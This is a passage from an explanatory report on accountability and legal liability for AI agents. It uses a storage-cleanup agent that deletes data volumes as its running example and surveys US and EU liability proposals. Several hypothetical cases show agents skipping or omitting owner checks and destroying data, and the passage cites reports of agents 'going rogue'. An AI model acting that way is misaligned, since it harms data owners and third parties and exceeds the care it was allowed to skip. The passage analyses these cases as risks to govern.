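| Process | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0.41 |

The gap between outcome and process accountability widened during the tournament. The comparison with no accountability is weaker, because forecasters in that group joined by a different route and had no training. Process accountability had one advantage, in that its forecasters wrote explanations that helped other people more. Chang and colleagues tested only one version of each system, and a process score that rewards frequent updates and clicks on news stories may be a poor measure of good thinking.

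Whether process accountability helps also depends on the type of task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability helped when each clue simply added to the answer, but it gave no such advantage when the clues interacted. Clues would interact if, for example, a blank owner field signalled danger only on volumes whose owner had recently left.

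Results still influence people who pay attention to process. In Markman and Tetlock's *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, people held accountable for their process reacted more strongly than others to the difference between winning clearly and nearly losing.

The forecasters were held accountable for their average accuracy over many questions, where much of the luck cancels out, so this doesn't support judging anyone by one lost volume. A company could hold the team that runs the storage agent accountable for a year's net savings, counting both destroyed data and time spent on the agent's questions. A year's results provide almost no information about harms as rare as losing the backups, so for those the company has to examine the process.

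### Stating the expected loss rate in advance

A company can prevent the excuse if, before deployment, it writes down the policy, the loss rate it expects, and the number of losses at which it will stop. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) propose something similar for intelligence agencies. Critics blame these agencies for false alarms after one event and for missed warnings after the next, so Tetlock and Mellers want the opposing sides to agree on performance measures, including measures of accuracy.

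The storage company could write that it expects one loss in 2,000 deletions and will pause the agent at the eleventh loss in a year, when the $200,000 reserve runs out. An agent that always checks has about a 4% chance of reaching that limit, and one that skips 1 check in 20 has a 62% chance. Over a year, the monthly limit of three losses would catch the agent that skips checks about as often, but it has a 16% chance of pausing the one that always checks. An agent that never checks would usually use up the year's allowance in little more than a month.

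If the company states an expected loss rate above about 1 volume in 1,070, even if only to avoid ever having to stop, it admits that it chose the wrong policy. At 1 in 500, for example, checked deletion is worth $10 by the company's own figures, while asking a person is worth $27.

The commitment also protects a sound policy from being changed in anger after the third loss of the year. The company should treat knowing breaches separately, with a limit of one, and still review each unforeseen harm individually.

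### Negligence and strict liability

The law has two main ways of making somebody pay for an accident. Under negligence, the injured party has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, so the court examines the defendant's decision. Under strict liability, even a careful defendant pays for the harm, though product law usually still requires that the product was defective.

Suppose the lost data belongs to an outside firm that stores files with the company. If courts require only precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, the company must check for an owner but need not ask a person. Under negligence, the company then pays nothing for a loss that occurs despite the check, and the outside firm bears an average of $10 per deletion. Under strict liability, the company pays that $10. It still chooses checked deletion, because asking a person would cost $15 and save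 $8.

The two rules therefore lead the company to take the same care in this case, but to delete different amounts. Deleting some small volumes may save the company only $6 each. If a court looks only at how carefully the company deletes, the company still gains by deleting them, even though each deletion costs outsiders $10. Under strict liability, the company would leave them alone. It would also have a reason to look for safeguards that no court would have thought to require.

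The case for strict liability is stronger when careful agents still cause a lot of harm. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), an article from The Conversation republished by Factkeepers, argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue. Strict liability also leaves less room for outcome bias, since the court doesn't have to judge the decision behind the harm.

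Strict liability can make agents too cautious, though, if it falls on a party that doesn't bear the cost of caution. A developer that pays for every loss saves $8 per volume by making the agent ask a person, but the customer spends $15 answering. Customers could demand a lower price for such an agent, but only if they notice how much of their time it takes. Strict liability may also give other people less reason to back up their data.

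Neither rule does anything about an unchecked deletion that happens to destroy nothing, because nobody has a loss to sue over. A regulator that can fine a company for breaking a safety rule can deal with those cases.

### Current proposals in the US and EU

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful its developer has to be.

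The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, contains both kinds of liability. Its negligence rule on design is close to the test of a sound policy. The claimant has to prove that a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The bill waives the first requirement for manifestly unreasonable designs. It counts a system's unexpected behaviours as part of its design, so a developer couldn't avoid liability simply because it never intended them.

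The bill also makes developers strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even one made with "all possible care". The claimant still has to show a defect, so a deletion that was checked first but still caused harm might not qualify. Under the negligence rule, a court could infer a defect from the incident if such harm ordinarily comes from defects and something else wasn't the sole cause. That inference would be sound for a harm that only bad agents cause, but good agents also lose volumes, so it would be a mistake to infer a defect from a lost volume. A company that merely deploys the agent would generally be liable only if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the agent, or if the developer couldn't be made to pay.

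Other US proposals lean towards one approach or the other:

- A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains. That is close to negligence.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
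- A bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
- The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, mention no exception for developers who took care, which suggests something nearer to strict liability. The bill would also bring in civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

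The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament want new legislation because the recent agent incidents exposed gaps in the protection of people and businesses. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's work on technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough to handle autonomous agents. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, imposes liability without fault for defective software. But it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not cover the sales team's lost volume.
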